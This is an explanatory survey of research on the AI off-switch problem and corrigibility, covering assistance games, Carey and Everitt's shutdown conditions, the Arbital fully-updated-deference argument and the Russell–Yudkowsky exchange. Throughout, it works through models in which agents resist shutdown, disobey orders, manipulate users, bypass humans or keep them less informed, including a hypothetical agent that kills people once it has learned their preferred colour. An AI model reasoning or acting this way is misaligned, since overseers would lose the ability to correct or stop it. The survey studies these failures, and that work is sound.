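Questions take up a person's time even when the answers are perfect. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a LessWrong post on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), Freedman and Gleave (2022) examine what happens to the off-switch result when this time is counted as a loss. A robot should then ask only if the expected gain is larger than the loss. When Alice never made mistakes, asking gained Rob 8, 0.5 and 0.005 for the three ranges of hotel values. If interrupting her reduces the payoff by 1, he asks only in the first case.

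A robot that sometimes acts without asking, but still shuts down when told to, may be what people want. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would never do anything its owner objected to, but it would demand so much attention that it would be practically useless. The danger in letting a robot act without asking is that it uses its own estimates to decide which questions are worth asking, so an overconfident robot will ask too little.

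Freedman and Gleave also let the game run for many rounds. Their example has 100 rounds, with action *a* worth −1 each time and action *b* worth +1. The robot proposes *a* in the first round, and the human tells it to shut off. In a single-round game it would comply because it has learned that *a* does harm. Here it still has 99 rounds in which *b* might be useful. If it thinks *b* is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, staying on and proposing *b* next is worth 0.5 × 99 = 49.5, compared with 0 for shutting down. So it stays on despite the order, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes *b* in the next.

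This robot misread the human only because she had no better way to express herself. Freedman and Gleave add a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal without asking for a shutdown. A rational human who thought the robot had anything useful left to offer would say "wait", so the robot can now conclude from "shut off" that it has nothing to gain by staying on. But this fix requires the robot to trust her judgment of everything it might do later, which is much harder to judge than one hotel.

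People make more mistakes about long, complicated plans than about single actions, and a robot that models these mistakes has more reason to discount their answers. Freedman and Gleave suggest having the human approve only plans in which the robot checks with her at each small step. That makes her answers more reliable, but longer plans then require more questions, which adds to the burden that made the robot stop asking. One reader of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* also objected that small steps can be hard to judge. Someone asked to approve individual bits sent over an internet connection would have little idea what they were allowing.

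Freedman and Gleave find some reassurance in how their robots fail. Those that disobey tend to pause, gather information or fall back on cautious behaviour, and are unlikely to carry out the action the human rejected. The robot in the 100-round game fits this pattern, since it disobeys the order to shut off but never performs *a*. Rob fits it less well, because he will book the hotel Alice refused if he thinks her refusals are unreliable enough. Freedman and Gleave propose treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, and ask how far an agent can depart from the strict definition before it becomes dangerous.

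### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The human and the robot may also have different information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the human is perfectly rational and can be consulted without penalty, but lets each player see only part of the situation. In its File Deletion game, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she can see which. The assistant has code for the job, and only the assistant can see whether it is legacy code written for version 1.0 or modern code written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

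| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for her decision. Running unknown code on version 1.0 is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. Running it on version 2.0 is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she approves. The average payoff over the four combinations is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

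The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking, which is worth +1 on average, and waits only when the code is modern. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. Their average payoff is now (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. A rational assistant therefore bypasses a rational human half the time, even though they want the same thing and she knows something it doesn't.

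Whether the assistant should defer is simple to settle in two limiting cases. If the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, some optimal pair of policies has the assistant always defer. The original off-switch game is an example, because its robot has no private information. If instead the assistant knows everything relevant that the human knows, it never needs to defer, because the human couldn't catch any mistake that it wouldn't catch itself. This holds even if neither knows the whole truth.

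Between these extremes, a better-informed human does not always receive more deference. Garber and colleagues show this with an example that has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant's best policy is to wait for her decision every time. She approves only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant's best policy is to run type A code without asking and wait only with type B. She then refuses type B code on version 1.0 and allows it on the other two versions, and the average payoff rises to 4/3.

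Her extra knowledge makes her a better judge of type B code only if she knows the code is type B. The assistant reveals this by asking her only about type B. If it always waited for her instead, her better information would still raise the average from 1 to 7/6, only 1/6 less than it gets by bypassing her in the other cases.

The obvious remedy is for the assistant and the human to communicate first. In the original File Deletion game, an assistant that could report the type of code could leave every decision to the human, and the average payoff would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that this works whenever the assistant can report everything it has observed. But if it can send only a limited number of different messages, allowing one more can make it switch from always waiting for the human to almost never waiting. Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less.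 More information or communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but deference does not reliably rise with that payoff.

That last guarantee assumes a human who draws the right conclusions from the assistant's choice to wait. Garber and colleagues also study a human who ignores what the waiting reveals. Giving her more information can lower the payoff, which could give the assistant a reason to keep her less informed.

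Garber and colleagues argue that losing deference can matter even when the optimal policies give the human the highest possible payoff, because the payoff in the model may not capture everything she cares about. A policy that maximises it by avoiding shutdown could then be worse for her than it appears. They leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes an agent with separate utilities for following commands and for telling the truth, and reports that the agent's willingness to wait doesn't depend on what the human and the agent each know. In that design, the agent values deference directly, so deference no longer has to follow from uncertainty about human preferences.

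### A human who cannot choose

Most versions of the game leave out how the robot learns about the human. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add an earlier stage in which the human sends a message about her preferences. In their example, she compares risottos made with different amounts of butter. The robot uses her comparisons to estimate how much she would like any amount, then decides whether to serve a new recipe, serve her usual one or let her choose. She is *boundedly rational*, which here means she sometimes picks the worse of two similar recipes.

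The results agree with those of the original game in that uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for a robot to defer to a fallible human. If messages reduce the payoff, a robot that is already certain of the answer stops deferring even to a human who never errs, because it would learn nothing from the message.

Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot received 30 noisy comparisons. Three versions of the robot tracked their uncertainty, using approximations of different quality, and made broadly similar decisions. A fourth used only its single best estimate of the human's tastes, as an ordinary neural network would, and never deferred. Its estimate contained errors, as any learner's would, but its calculations didn't account for them. The researchers conclude that designers shouldn't build assistants on models that ignore uncertainty. The experiment supports this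 for robots that explicitly calculate whether to defer, but is weaker evidence for systems that learn when to ask in some other way.

The same paper proves that the human has nothing to gain by lying in such a game, because the robot will use whatever it learns to serve her. This removes one of Neth's sources of misleading answers, as long as the robot shares her payoff. She can still be confused or deceive herself.

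Some of a person's apparent errors may come from being asked to choose between options she cannot rank. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers people who judge options by more than one standard. Suppose one option scores 9.1 on the first standard and 8.9 on the second, while another scores 9.5 and 3.1. Neither is better on both, so someone with no fixed way to trade off the standards may be unable to rank them. Her preferences are then *incomplete*. If the robot requires her to choose anyway, she may pick one option today and the other tomorrow, and the robot will interpret her inconsistency as error.

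A robot defers less to a human whose answers look unreliable. If it fits a single error rate to all her answers, forcing her to choose when she can't will also make it discount her answers to questions on which she has a clear view. People who compare language models' answers to provide preference data for training usually have to pick a winner too. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people say that they can't choose, and giving the robot a model with several utility functions to interpret that reply.

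A similar problem arises when two options are too close in value for a person to tell apart. In one noise model, a person forced to choose between options whose values differ by exactly σ, the limit of her discernment, picks the worse one about 24% of the time. If she can decline to choose, the robot doesn't receive a false preference.

For shutdown itself, the later paper replaces trade-offs with *lexical priority* for the shutdown instruction. The agent first compares its options by whether they obey and considers the task only to break ties, so no gain on the task can justify disobedience. Ordinary utilities can't represent this, because they always let a large enough gain in one respect outweigh a given loss in another. The agent also has to prefer shutdown only when the human asks for it. If it always preferred being off, it would have a reason to get someone to press the button. As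 with the separate utilities for commands and truth, designers would be building in obedience directly.

### Sufficient conditions for shutting down

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define three properties that together are enough to keep a human safe around an agent she can ask to shut down. The agent is *obedient* if it is sure to shut down whenever she asks, including in situations where she wouldn't normally ask. The human is *vigilant* if she asks whenever she expects to be better off with the agent shut down, though she may also ask when there is no need. The agent is *cautious* if shutting it down would leave her no worse off than a neutral level, set at zero. Without caution, an agent could make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human would never ask it to shut down.

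Together, these properties guarantee that the agent does no harm on average. The human requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, and the agent complies. Her expected utility is therefore at least as high as it would be under shutdown, and caution ensures that shutdown's expected utility is at least zero.

An assistance agent tries to do what the human wants, so it can be expected at most to shut down whenever that would leave her better off. Carey and Everitt call this *shutdown alignment*, and it doesn't require the agent to listen to her. In their running example, a chatbot can manipulate its user's requests and can also ignore them. It could manipulate the user, work out what the user really wanted, and still shut down at the right times. But if the user came to care simply about being obeyed, the same behaviour would give the user a utility of −1, compared with 0 if the chatbot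 had shut down.

Another example shows how such a clever strategy can fail if the agent is wrong about the human. She has one of three preferences, and the agent can either leave her alone or manipulate her, which distorts her report in a way the agent believes it can decode. Manipulation brings some gain in the model, so the agent does best to manipulate her and decode her report. If it is wrong about how manipulation affects her, its expected utility is −2/3, which is worse than shutting down. Leaving her alone and doing as she asked would yield +2/3 whether or not the agent was wrong about this.

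Carey and Everitt prove that an assistance agent is shutdown aligned if four conditions hold. First, by the time it decides whether to shut down, the agent must have observed enough to know the human's preferences. Second, its decision must determine whether it shuts down, which isn't the case if it has already created other agents that carry on without it. Third, the human must never ask for shutdown when letting the agent continue would be better. Fourth, the agent must know everything the human had observed when she decided whether to ask for shutdown, apart from her preferences. Alice breaks the third condition when she refuses a hotel she would have liked, and the assistant in the File Deletion game fails the fourth because it can't see the version number.

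These conditions make the agent shut down when it should, but not necessarily because the human told it to. Carey and Everitt prove separately that a shutdown-aligned agent will keep the human vigilant and follow her requests if it is cautious, controls its own shutdown, doesn't shut down in every case, and is uncertain enough about her values. Whenever she might ask for shutdown or fail to be vigilant, the agent must give some probability to shutdown being better for her. The two results are hard to combine because the first requires the agent to have learned what she wants, while the second requires it to be still unsure.

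## The objection that deference ends once the agent has learned enough

An agent that defers because it is unsure what people want has less reason to defer as it learns more. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn, it learns nothing new from human decisions and has no reason to accept a veto or a shutdown. If the agent can foresee that point, it may have no reason to accept either now.

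This objection, known as *fully updated deference*, comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* is the standard statement of it. It begins with the case for uncertainty, then gives the agent one more option.

### Why an unsure agent would accept shutdown

Thorstad (2026) gives a recent version of the case for uncertainty in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, where he responds to a theorem by Elliott Thornley. The theorem is about an agent that can prevent people from pressing its shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about the outcomes of its actions and not about whether it interfered with the button. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent people from pressing the button whenever it prefers what would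 happen if the button stayed unpressed.

Thorstad objects that nobody in this model has asked the agent to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is a credible sign that carrying on could end in catastrophe, and a small change in the probability of catastrophe can matter a great deal. Suppose an agent believes that carrying on has a 99.9% chance of being worth +10 and a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe worth −1,000. The expected value of carrying on is about +9. If people are 50 times as likely to request shutdown when catastrophe is coming as when it isn't, a request raises the probability of catastrophe to about 4.8% and lowers the expected value to about −38.

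Arbital describes in more detail what the agent would be comparing. Suppose the agent gives equal probability to three possible objectives, U₁, U₂ and U₃, and no single outcome is close to the best on all three. The agent also believes that people know which objective is true, in the sense that, left to themselves, they will bring about an outcome that does fairly well on it. The agent starts by pursuing U₁. Then it sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button, concludes that U₁ is wrong, and divides its probability evenly between U₂ and U₃.

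It now has five options. It can carry on with U₁, switch to U₂, switch to U₃, pursue the average of U₂ and U₃, or shut down and leave people to pursue what they want. Carrying on with U₁ makes no sense any more, and pursuing the average is at least as good as betting on U₂ or U₃ alone. Let *m* be the outcome the agent would reach by pursuing the average, and let *h*₂ and *h*₃ be the outcomes people would reach if the true objective were U₂ or U₃. The agent prefers to shut down when

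0.5 × U₂(*m*) + 0.5 × U₃(*m*) < 0.5 × U₂(*h*₂) + 0.5 × U₃(*h*₃).

This can hold even if people are much less capable than the agent. Suppose the agent could score 1 on either objective if it knew which was true, but effort spent on one scores nothing on the other. Pursuing the average of the two then scores 0.5. If people would score 0.6 by pursuing the true objective, the agent does best to shut down, but if they would score only 0.3, it does better to stay on. In Arbital's example, an agent knows that people want either paperclips or staples. Filling half the universe with each would probably score higher on average than anything people would plausibly do themselves.

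Shutdown becomes more attractive as the number of possible objectives grows. With ten equally likely objectives that conflict in the same way, a guess is worth only 0.1. If human control is still worth 0.3, the agent accepts shutdown, as it would with four or more objectives. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a plain-language account of the dispute, argues that people might want any of a million things, so human control would only have to be slightly connected to the true objective to be better than a guess.

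The objectives also have to conflict sharply. Suppose instead that the score on each objective is the square root of the share of effort the agent gives it, so that a little effort achieves a lot. If the agent divides its effort equally among the ten objectives, it scores about 0.32 on each. That is slightly better than the result under human control, so the agent no longer prefers to shut down.

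### The sixth option

A capable agent can also avoid being shut down, gather more evidence about which objective is true, and then pursue that one. Suppose that staying on would let the agent in the ten-objective example identify the true objective with probability 0.9, and that it scores zero if it gets this wrong.

| What the agent does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Guesses one objective and pursues it | 0.1 |
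| Shuts down and leaves people in control | 0.3 |
| Stays on, learns the objective and pursues it | 0.9 |

Staying on is now the agent's best option, and would be even if the agent expected to identify the objective only one time in three.

In the off-switch game, the value of information gave the robot a reason to wait for the human, but here it gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off. Learning the objective before acting raises the agent's expected score from 0.1 to 0.9, and it can't learn once it is off. The robot in the off-switch game, by contrast, could learn only from the human, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name as an important limitation of their model. As an agent with other sources learns from them, its incentive to defer can shrink as quickly as Rob's did when he grew more confident about the hotel.

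An agent can keep consulting people after it has stopped deferring to them. In the example from Astral Codex Ten, an agent wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, and its best guess is blue. When people try to shut it down, they argue that it can never be sure of the colour on its own, whereas people left to themselves would fill the universe with good things, many of them in the right colour. The agent asks what the colour is. Once they tell it red, it has no more use for their control, and it kills them and makes red paperclips.

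Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* takes this further. If designers tie an agent's uncertainty to its programmers, a sufficiently advanced agent would by default take the programmers apart to learn everything about them, down to the molecular level, and then act on what it had learned. This assumes that the agent either lacks good evidence that people object to being taken apart or gives their objection little weight. An agent with ordinary knowledge of human preferences might learn what it needed by asking questions and reading, but it would still have no reason to accept shutdown once it had finished learning.

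The figure of 0.3 for human control assumes that people would have to manage without the agent. In practice they might repair it and switch it back on. If the agent expects the repaired version to score 0.95, it should accept shutdown after all, provided it agrees that the repair is an improvement. Fixing a broken sensor would qualify, but changing how the agent learns what people want might not, because it can judge the change only by its present way of learning. Arbital argues that if the programmers' new method would lead to a different objective, the agent has the same reason to resist as an agent with a fixed objective that the programmers want to rewrite. A reader of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes this as having only one level of corrigibility, meaning that people can correct the agent's beliefs about its objective but not the way it forms those beliefs.

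### Why the agent may resist before it has learned anything

Suppose the agent expects to need a week to identify the true objective, and on Monday its programmers ask it to shut down. If it considers only what it could do with its current knowledge, continuing has a value of 0.1 and shutting down 0.3, so it accepts. If it also considers what it could do a week later, the value of continuing rises to 0.9, so it refuses. It is equally uncertain in both cases, so its uncertainty protects people only if the agent is short-sighted or doesn't expect to learn much.

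The agent may still accept shutdown if it has little chance of evading it. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *p* and loses the agent *c* points either way, and that people take control if it fails. The attempt is worth 0.3 + 0.6*p* − *c*, so the agent tries whenever 0.6*p* is greater than *c*. A robot that was certain of its score used the same test to decide whether to slip through the locked ward door. With a one-in-ten chance of success, a loss of 0.06 would deter the agent, but it would then be obeying because the attempt would probably fail, not because it expects people to choose better.

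Arbital supports the point about foresight by noting that a Bayesian agent cannot expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction, because if it did, it would already have moved them. Suppose people can predict that an agent, after seeing all the evidence it can collect, will want to run things without human interference. An agent at least as good at prediction can work this out too, and will act on it now. It can do so without knowing which of the ten objectives it will settle on, as long as it expects to settle on one and then do better than people would. Arbital concludes that a sufficiently intelligent agent would be no more willing to accept correction than one given the final objective at the start.

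That conclusion applies only to shutdown and correction. While the agent is still unsure, it has good reason to ask questions and avoid steps it can't undo, which an agent with a fixed objective may not have. Arbital accepts that such caution could follow from the agent's own reasoning, for example if it learns that the world is fragile and that it will do much better by waiting another month before trying anything large.

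The agent can also stop learning before it is certain. In an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten with Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, Yudkowsky argues that an agent stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining doubts, or when such evidence is worth less than the effort of getting it. If the agent is 90% sure of an objective, and further study would raise this to 95% but lose it 0.06 through delay, it will stop. Yudkowsky adds that the agent can foresee this point and will defend itself in advance.

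### Keeping the objective hidden

If the problem is that the agent expects to learn more, designers might try to make the objective impossible to learn. According to Arbital, this removes the agent's reason to trust people.

In the ten-objective example, human control is worth 0.3 because people pursue whichever objective is true. Their behavior must therefore depend on which one it is, so an agent can work out the true objective by watching them. Designers could prevent this by having the agent believe that people would behave the same way whatever the true objective was. But if the objectives conflict, that behavior can score 0.3 on only one of the ten and nothing on the rest. Human control is then worth 0.03 on average, less than the agent's own guess.

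The remaining possibility is that people would do something that scores 0.3 on all ten objectives at once. The objectives would then conflict less sharply than the argument for shutdown requires. If people can find an outcome that is tolerable on every objective, a more capable agent can probably find one that is better on all of them, so it has no need to hand over control.

An agent could also be unsure about something that is unrelated to human behaviour and that no observation could settle. It would then have no reason to consult people, and it would act on the average of its possible objectives, like any agent that maximises expected reward and has nothing left to learn.

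There may be intermediate cases. People's behaviour could be informative but slow to interpret, so that the agent expects to be only 20% sure of the objective by the time it has to act. Human control, at 0.3, would then still be the better choice. Such an agent would defer for as long as people understood their own wishes much better than it could. Designers who relied on this would need the agent to remain bad at learning from human behaviour, and greater capability would tend to make it better at that.

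### What a refusal tells the agent about itself

Russell replies in the same exchange that staying on to observe is itself an action, and the off-switch game applies to it too. The agent can say that it would like to keep watching and let a human decide. Unless it already knows what the human will say, it does better to ask, because continuing to run might do harm it hasn't noticed. Russell gives the examples of an agent using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks. He asks what the problem is with letting the agent carry on if it is absolutely sure to be harmless while it observes.

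This is a good answer if people have not yet decided. In the argument for the sixth option, though, they are already on their way to the button, and the agent has to interpret their decision. If it believes they have taken into account everything it could learn by staying on, their decision means they expect it to do worse than they would, even after it has learned. If it thinks they have underestimated its ability to learn, it will treat their decision as a mistake.

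The method used earlier for written rules can estimate how much evidence the agent would need. Suppose the agent thinks its way of learning has a 90% chance of leading to the true objective and a 10% chance of leading somewhere worthless. Suppose also that people request shutdown 80% of the time when its learning is going wrong and 10% of the time when it isn't. A request raises the chance that its learning is going wrong to 47%. Staying on is now worth 0.53, which is more than 0.3, so the agent refuses. The agent would accept only if a request were at least 21 times as likely when its learning is going wrong as when it isn't. People who spot 80% of real failures would therefore have to raise false alarms in fewer than 4% of the other cases.

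So a sufficiently reliable request can stop even an agent that has thought of the sixth option, provided the agent can take seriously that its learning is going wrong. An agent can easily allow for mistakes in its own calculations, but has much more trouble allowing for a mistake in the rule that defines what it is trying to learn. Arbital calls this difficulty the fundamental obstacle. When the agent sees people heading for the button, it treats that like any other evidence, updates its beliefs, and concludes that it should act on them. Designers would want it to conclude instead that its beliefs about the objective will be wrong even after it has allowed for people's objections.

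Arbital compares this to a puzzle in decision theory called Death in Damascus. Death, an excellent predictor, tells someone that they will die in whichever city they choose, Damascus or Aleppo. Whichever they choose, they then have reason to think they should have chosen the other. Similarly, the agent would have to believe that any conclusion it reached about its objective was wrong, except the conclusion that it should shut down. Some non-standard decision theories can represent the puzzle, and Arbital suggests this as a direction for research, but it doesn't claim that any of them would produce an agent that shuts down.

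### How obedience falls as a robot learns

The Arbital argument concerns very capable agents and contains no measurements. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a more modest version with proofs and simulations. In their model, a human gives a robot an order at every step, and the robot can follow it or do something else. They share a reward, a weighted sum of an action's features, but only the human knows the weights, and the robot learns about them from the orders. The human is noisily rational, so some orders are mistakes.

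The researchers track the robot's *obedience*, the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage*, the average extra reward it gains by making its own choice instead of obeying. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so a robot must sometimes disobey to earn more reward than it would by following orders.

In a simple example, Alice always prefers one of two drinks, coffee or tea, but the robot doesn't know which. Her preferred drink is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0. She orders her preferred drink 80% of the time. The robot serves the drink she more likely prefers, given her orders so far, and follows her latest order in a tie.

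| Alice's order | Average reward if the robot always obeys | Average reward if it learns | Chance that the learning robot obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% |
| 3rd | 0.80 | 0.90 | 84% |
| 11th | 0.80 | 0.99 | 80% |
| After very many | 0.80 | 1.00 | 80% |

If Alice asks for coffee twice and then for tea, the robot brings coffee. In the long run it obeys her only when she orders what she really wants, and she is better off as a result.

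Milli and colleagues prove that this happens generally. If the robot's estimate of the weights converges on the truth, its advantage approaches its maximum, the difference between what perfect orders and the human's real orders would earn. Its obedience approaches the rate at which her orders are optimal. In their simulations, each step offered 10 actions with 10 features each, and the features and true weights were random draws from a bell curve. The human's β was 2, where a higher β again means more mistakes. The learning robot's advantage was positive and rose to the maximum, while its obedience fell until the robot followed only the optimal orders. A less rational human gained more from such a robot in the end, but the robot took longer to learn from her.

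Their theorems also separate the effect of learning from the effect of human error. The best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human never makes a mistake. It never finds a reason to disobey such a human, however much it learns about her, because she always orders what it would have chosen. In the Arbital argument, the agent resists even if people know exactly what they want, because they would be less able to achieve it without the agent.

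A robot's behaviour at the start depends on how it makes its estimate. The best possible robot combines the orders with its prior, so a strong prior can make it refuse the first order. If it starts 90% sure that Alice prefers coffee and she orders tea, it is still 69% sure she prefers coffee, so it brings her coffee. Milli and colleagues also study a robot that ignores the prior and uses the *maximum likelihood estimate*, the weights that make the orders so far most probable. This robot would bring Alice the tea. More generally, it follows the first order whenever any other robot that acts on estimated weights would, as long as the researchers set a generous upper limit on the size of the weights.

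The maximum likelihood robot is also unaffected by a wrong value of β. If it misjudges how often the human errs, all its estimated weights grow or shrink by the same factor, which doesn't change which action ranks highest. For the best possible robot, a wrong value can change which action it chooses and remove its theoretical advantage. In the coffee example, it would bring the tea if it believed Alice's orders were right 95% of the time, but not if it believed they were right only 80% of the time.

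### When the robot's model leaves something out

Milli and colleagues then gave the robot the wrong list of features. A robot with too few features obeyed less than it should have, and its advantage could become negative, meaning the human would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than one with the correct list, but its advantage was still positive and eventually reached the maximum.

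Suppose Alice wants coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, two thirds of her orders come in the morning, and the robot ignores the time of day. Overall, 60% of her orders are for coffee, so the robot becomes steadily more certain that she prefers coffee and treats her requests for tea as mistakes. In the end it always brings coffee, which is right 67% of the time, whereas obeying her would be right 80% of the time. A robot that tracked the weather as well as the time of day would have more possible explanations for an unexpected order, so it would take longer to dismiss one as a mistake, though it would eventually learn that the weather doesn't matter.

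Both robots stop deferring to Alice on some of her orders. This benefits her when the robot's model is correct and harms her when the model omits the time of day. The objection about fully updated deference therefore contains two claims that need separate support. The first is that deference based on uncertainty ends once the agent has learned what it expects to learn, if it then expects to do better than people would. The Arbital argument and the results of Milli and colleagues both support this. The second is that the end of deference is harmful, which depends on whether the agent has learned the right objective. Even on Arbital's account, designers could let an agent act on what it learned if they knew how to build one that would reliably learn what they want.

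Since a robot can't look up which features it is missing, Milli and colleagues propose a trial period. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it works out whether it would have followed that order if it had been the first. A maximum likelihood robot should nearly always follow a first order if some set of weights would make the ordered action the best one available.

An order can fail this test. Suppose three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the human asks for the middle one. The last action is best if the two weights add up to a positive number, and the first is best if the sum is negative. No weights make the middle action the single best choice, so the robot would never pick it. Occasional orders like this can be mistakes, but if they are common, the human is probably responding to something the robot can't see, and the robot goes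 on obeying after the trial.

In the simulations, a robot with this test did better than the ordinary learning robot when features were missing, and just as well when none were. But the trial can reveal only features that affect the orders people give during it. A delivery robot that received its first ten orders in empty corridors could pass the test without being able to represent a sleeping patient.

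## Whether the agent can end up confidently wrong

When an agent stops deferring, whether it has learned the right objective depends largely on its prior, its list of possible objectives, and its model of how human behaviour relates to them, all of which its designers built in before it began to learn. Evidence can correct beliefs the agent forms within this framework, but may not correct a mistake in the framework itself.

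### A robot with a sign error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) works out how one programming mistake can affect a robot that is uncertain about its objective. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Only the human knows which, and the robot learns about θ from her orders. In 10% of cases, the programmers have typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign, a possibility the robot doesn't consider.

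| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the risky action | +2 | −50 |
| Its value according to the faulty robot | +2 | +54 |
| Value of the safe action | +1 | +1 |

The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. It is unsure about θ and willing to learn from her, but it can learn only about θ from her orders, and it is wrong about how θ affects the reward. It also expects a rational human to order the risky action in both cases, so it treats any other order as a mistake.

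The sign error and θ = 1 occur together in 5% of cases, and the human loses 50 in each, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. She can never earn more than 2 in the other cases, so the expected value is negative however she gives orders. If she always orders the better action, the average is 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

A shutdown instruction makes no difference if the robot can decide whether to follow it, because a faulty robot that has started on the risky course values shutting down at 0 and continuing at 2 or more. Carey therefore considers a robot hard-coded to shut down when told to. The human can then order the safe action every time and shut the robot down if it starts on the risky course. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

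This only works if the robot can't avoid the situations in which the hard-coded rule applies. If it can, the faulty robot will avoid them, and the expected value becomes negative again. Carey tries compensating the robot for shutting down. If the compensation is large, even a working robot shuts down, and nobody gains anything. If the compensation equals what the robot expected to earn by continuing, the robot accepts shutdown when avoiding it would bring any loss, but avoids shutdown when that would bring any benefit.

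Carey's numbers are illustrative, and the 10% is not an estimate of how often programmers make such mistakes. Carey's point is that the theorems in favour of learning robots assume the robot has the correct posterior. If the reward function is wrong, the posterior might not approach the truth, however many orders the robot receives. An error in the prior can have the same effect.

The trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed can miss such errors too. Carey imagines a robot that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It watches the human perform the good action many times, predicts her choice correctly every time, and passes the trial. When it acts for itself, it performs the bad action. In 2026, Clark still cited Carey's result as a limit on how far uncertainty can secure deference.

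### Whether a prior can leave nothing out

Designers could respond by having the robot allow for a sign error. Suppose that a human who has no reason to order a shutdown does so by accident one time in 300. If slips are independent, the probability of three in a row is one in 27 million. Now suppose the robot gives a prior probability of one in a million to a sign error that would make people order a shutdown every time. After three shutdown orders, it puts the odds at about 27 to 1 in favor of a sign error, and it shuts down. A robot that gave the sign error zero probability would conclude that the human had slipped three times, and no number of further orders would change its view that they were all slips.

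Stuart Russell relies on this difference in his 2022 exchange with Yudkowsky, which Scott Alexander published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Alexander had illustrated the problem with an agent that was sure people wanted paperclips and unsure only about the colour. Russell objects that this could happen only if the agent's designers had given zero probability to every objective that didn't involve filling the universe with paperclips. An agent with a weak prior, which rules out very little, would gradually learn what people want. Until then it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing.

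Russell adds that leaving out the true objective may not matter if the prior includes one close to it. If an agent maximising that close objective gave people at least 99.9% of what they would get from an agent with the true objective, they would probably still be much better off than if they had relied on their own efforts.

This is convincing for near misses as Russell defines them, by their results, but an objective can resemble the true one in other ways and still have terrible results. Suppose people value ten things, and an agent that has learned only nine of them divides its resources equally among those nine. If the total value is the sum of the square roots of the ten shares, people get about 95% of the best possible result. If the total value is the product of the ten shares, they get nothing, because the tenth share is zero.

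Yudkowsky expects something closer to the second case. He thinks any learning rule that anyone now knows how to state would lead to an average objective far from human values, and that an agent maximising it would destroy everything people care about. He doesn't prove this in the exchange, and Russell doesn't supply a prior that would refute it. Alexander declines to judge between them but suggests that they disagree about whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing can correct. Russell's argument works unless this can happen, in which case Yudkowsky's does.

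They also disagree about how much designers gain by having an agent learn human values. Alexander had argued that this only moves the problem, because someone must still write a correct rule for learning them. Russell compares the task to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Nobody could guess the answer, but a programmer can write an algorithm and prove that it works. Yudkowsky accepts that a correct learning rule is almost certainly simpler than human values, and that finding one would be progress towards an agent that people never need to correct. He denies that it would be progress towards an agent that people can correct, because if the designers left out a line of the rule, the agent wouldn't let them put it back.

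The comparison with square roots also leaves out how easily people can check the answer. Anyone can square the result and compare it with the original number, but there is no similar test for whether an agent has learned human values.

Yudkowsky also doubts whether designers can give a modern system an objective about the outside world at all. Russell points out that some successful systems, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, combine learning with old-fashioned search, and future systems might do the same. Yudkowsky replies that this works for goals inside a game whose rules the programmers know completely, or for goals about sensor readings. A programmer can reward a system for producing a certain webcam image, but doesn't know how to make it care about the paperclips in front of the camera. A system that had learned to care about the image could be right about everything it was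 trying to learn and still not want what its designers wanted.

### Insurance against a wrong prior

Defenders of the uncertainty approach have tried to separate the problem of a wrong prior from the problem of deference. Suppose the true objective is among those the agent considers, and the agent refuses to shut down because it expects to do better for people by staying on. If it is right, the refusal does no harm (assuming people don't also value being obeyed), because shutting it down would have made people worse off. If it is wrong, it has a false belief, and a more capable agent should have fewer false beliefs.

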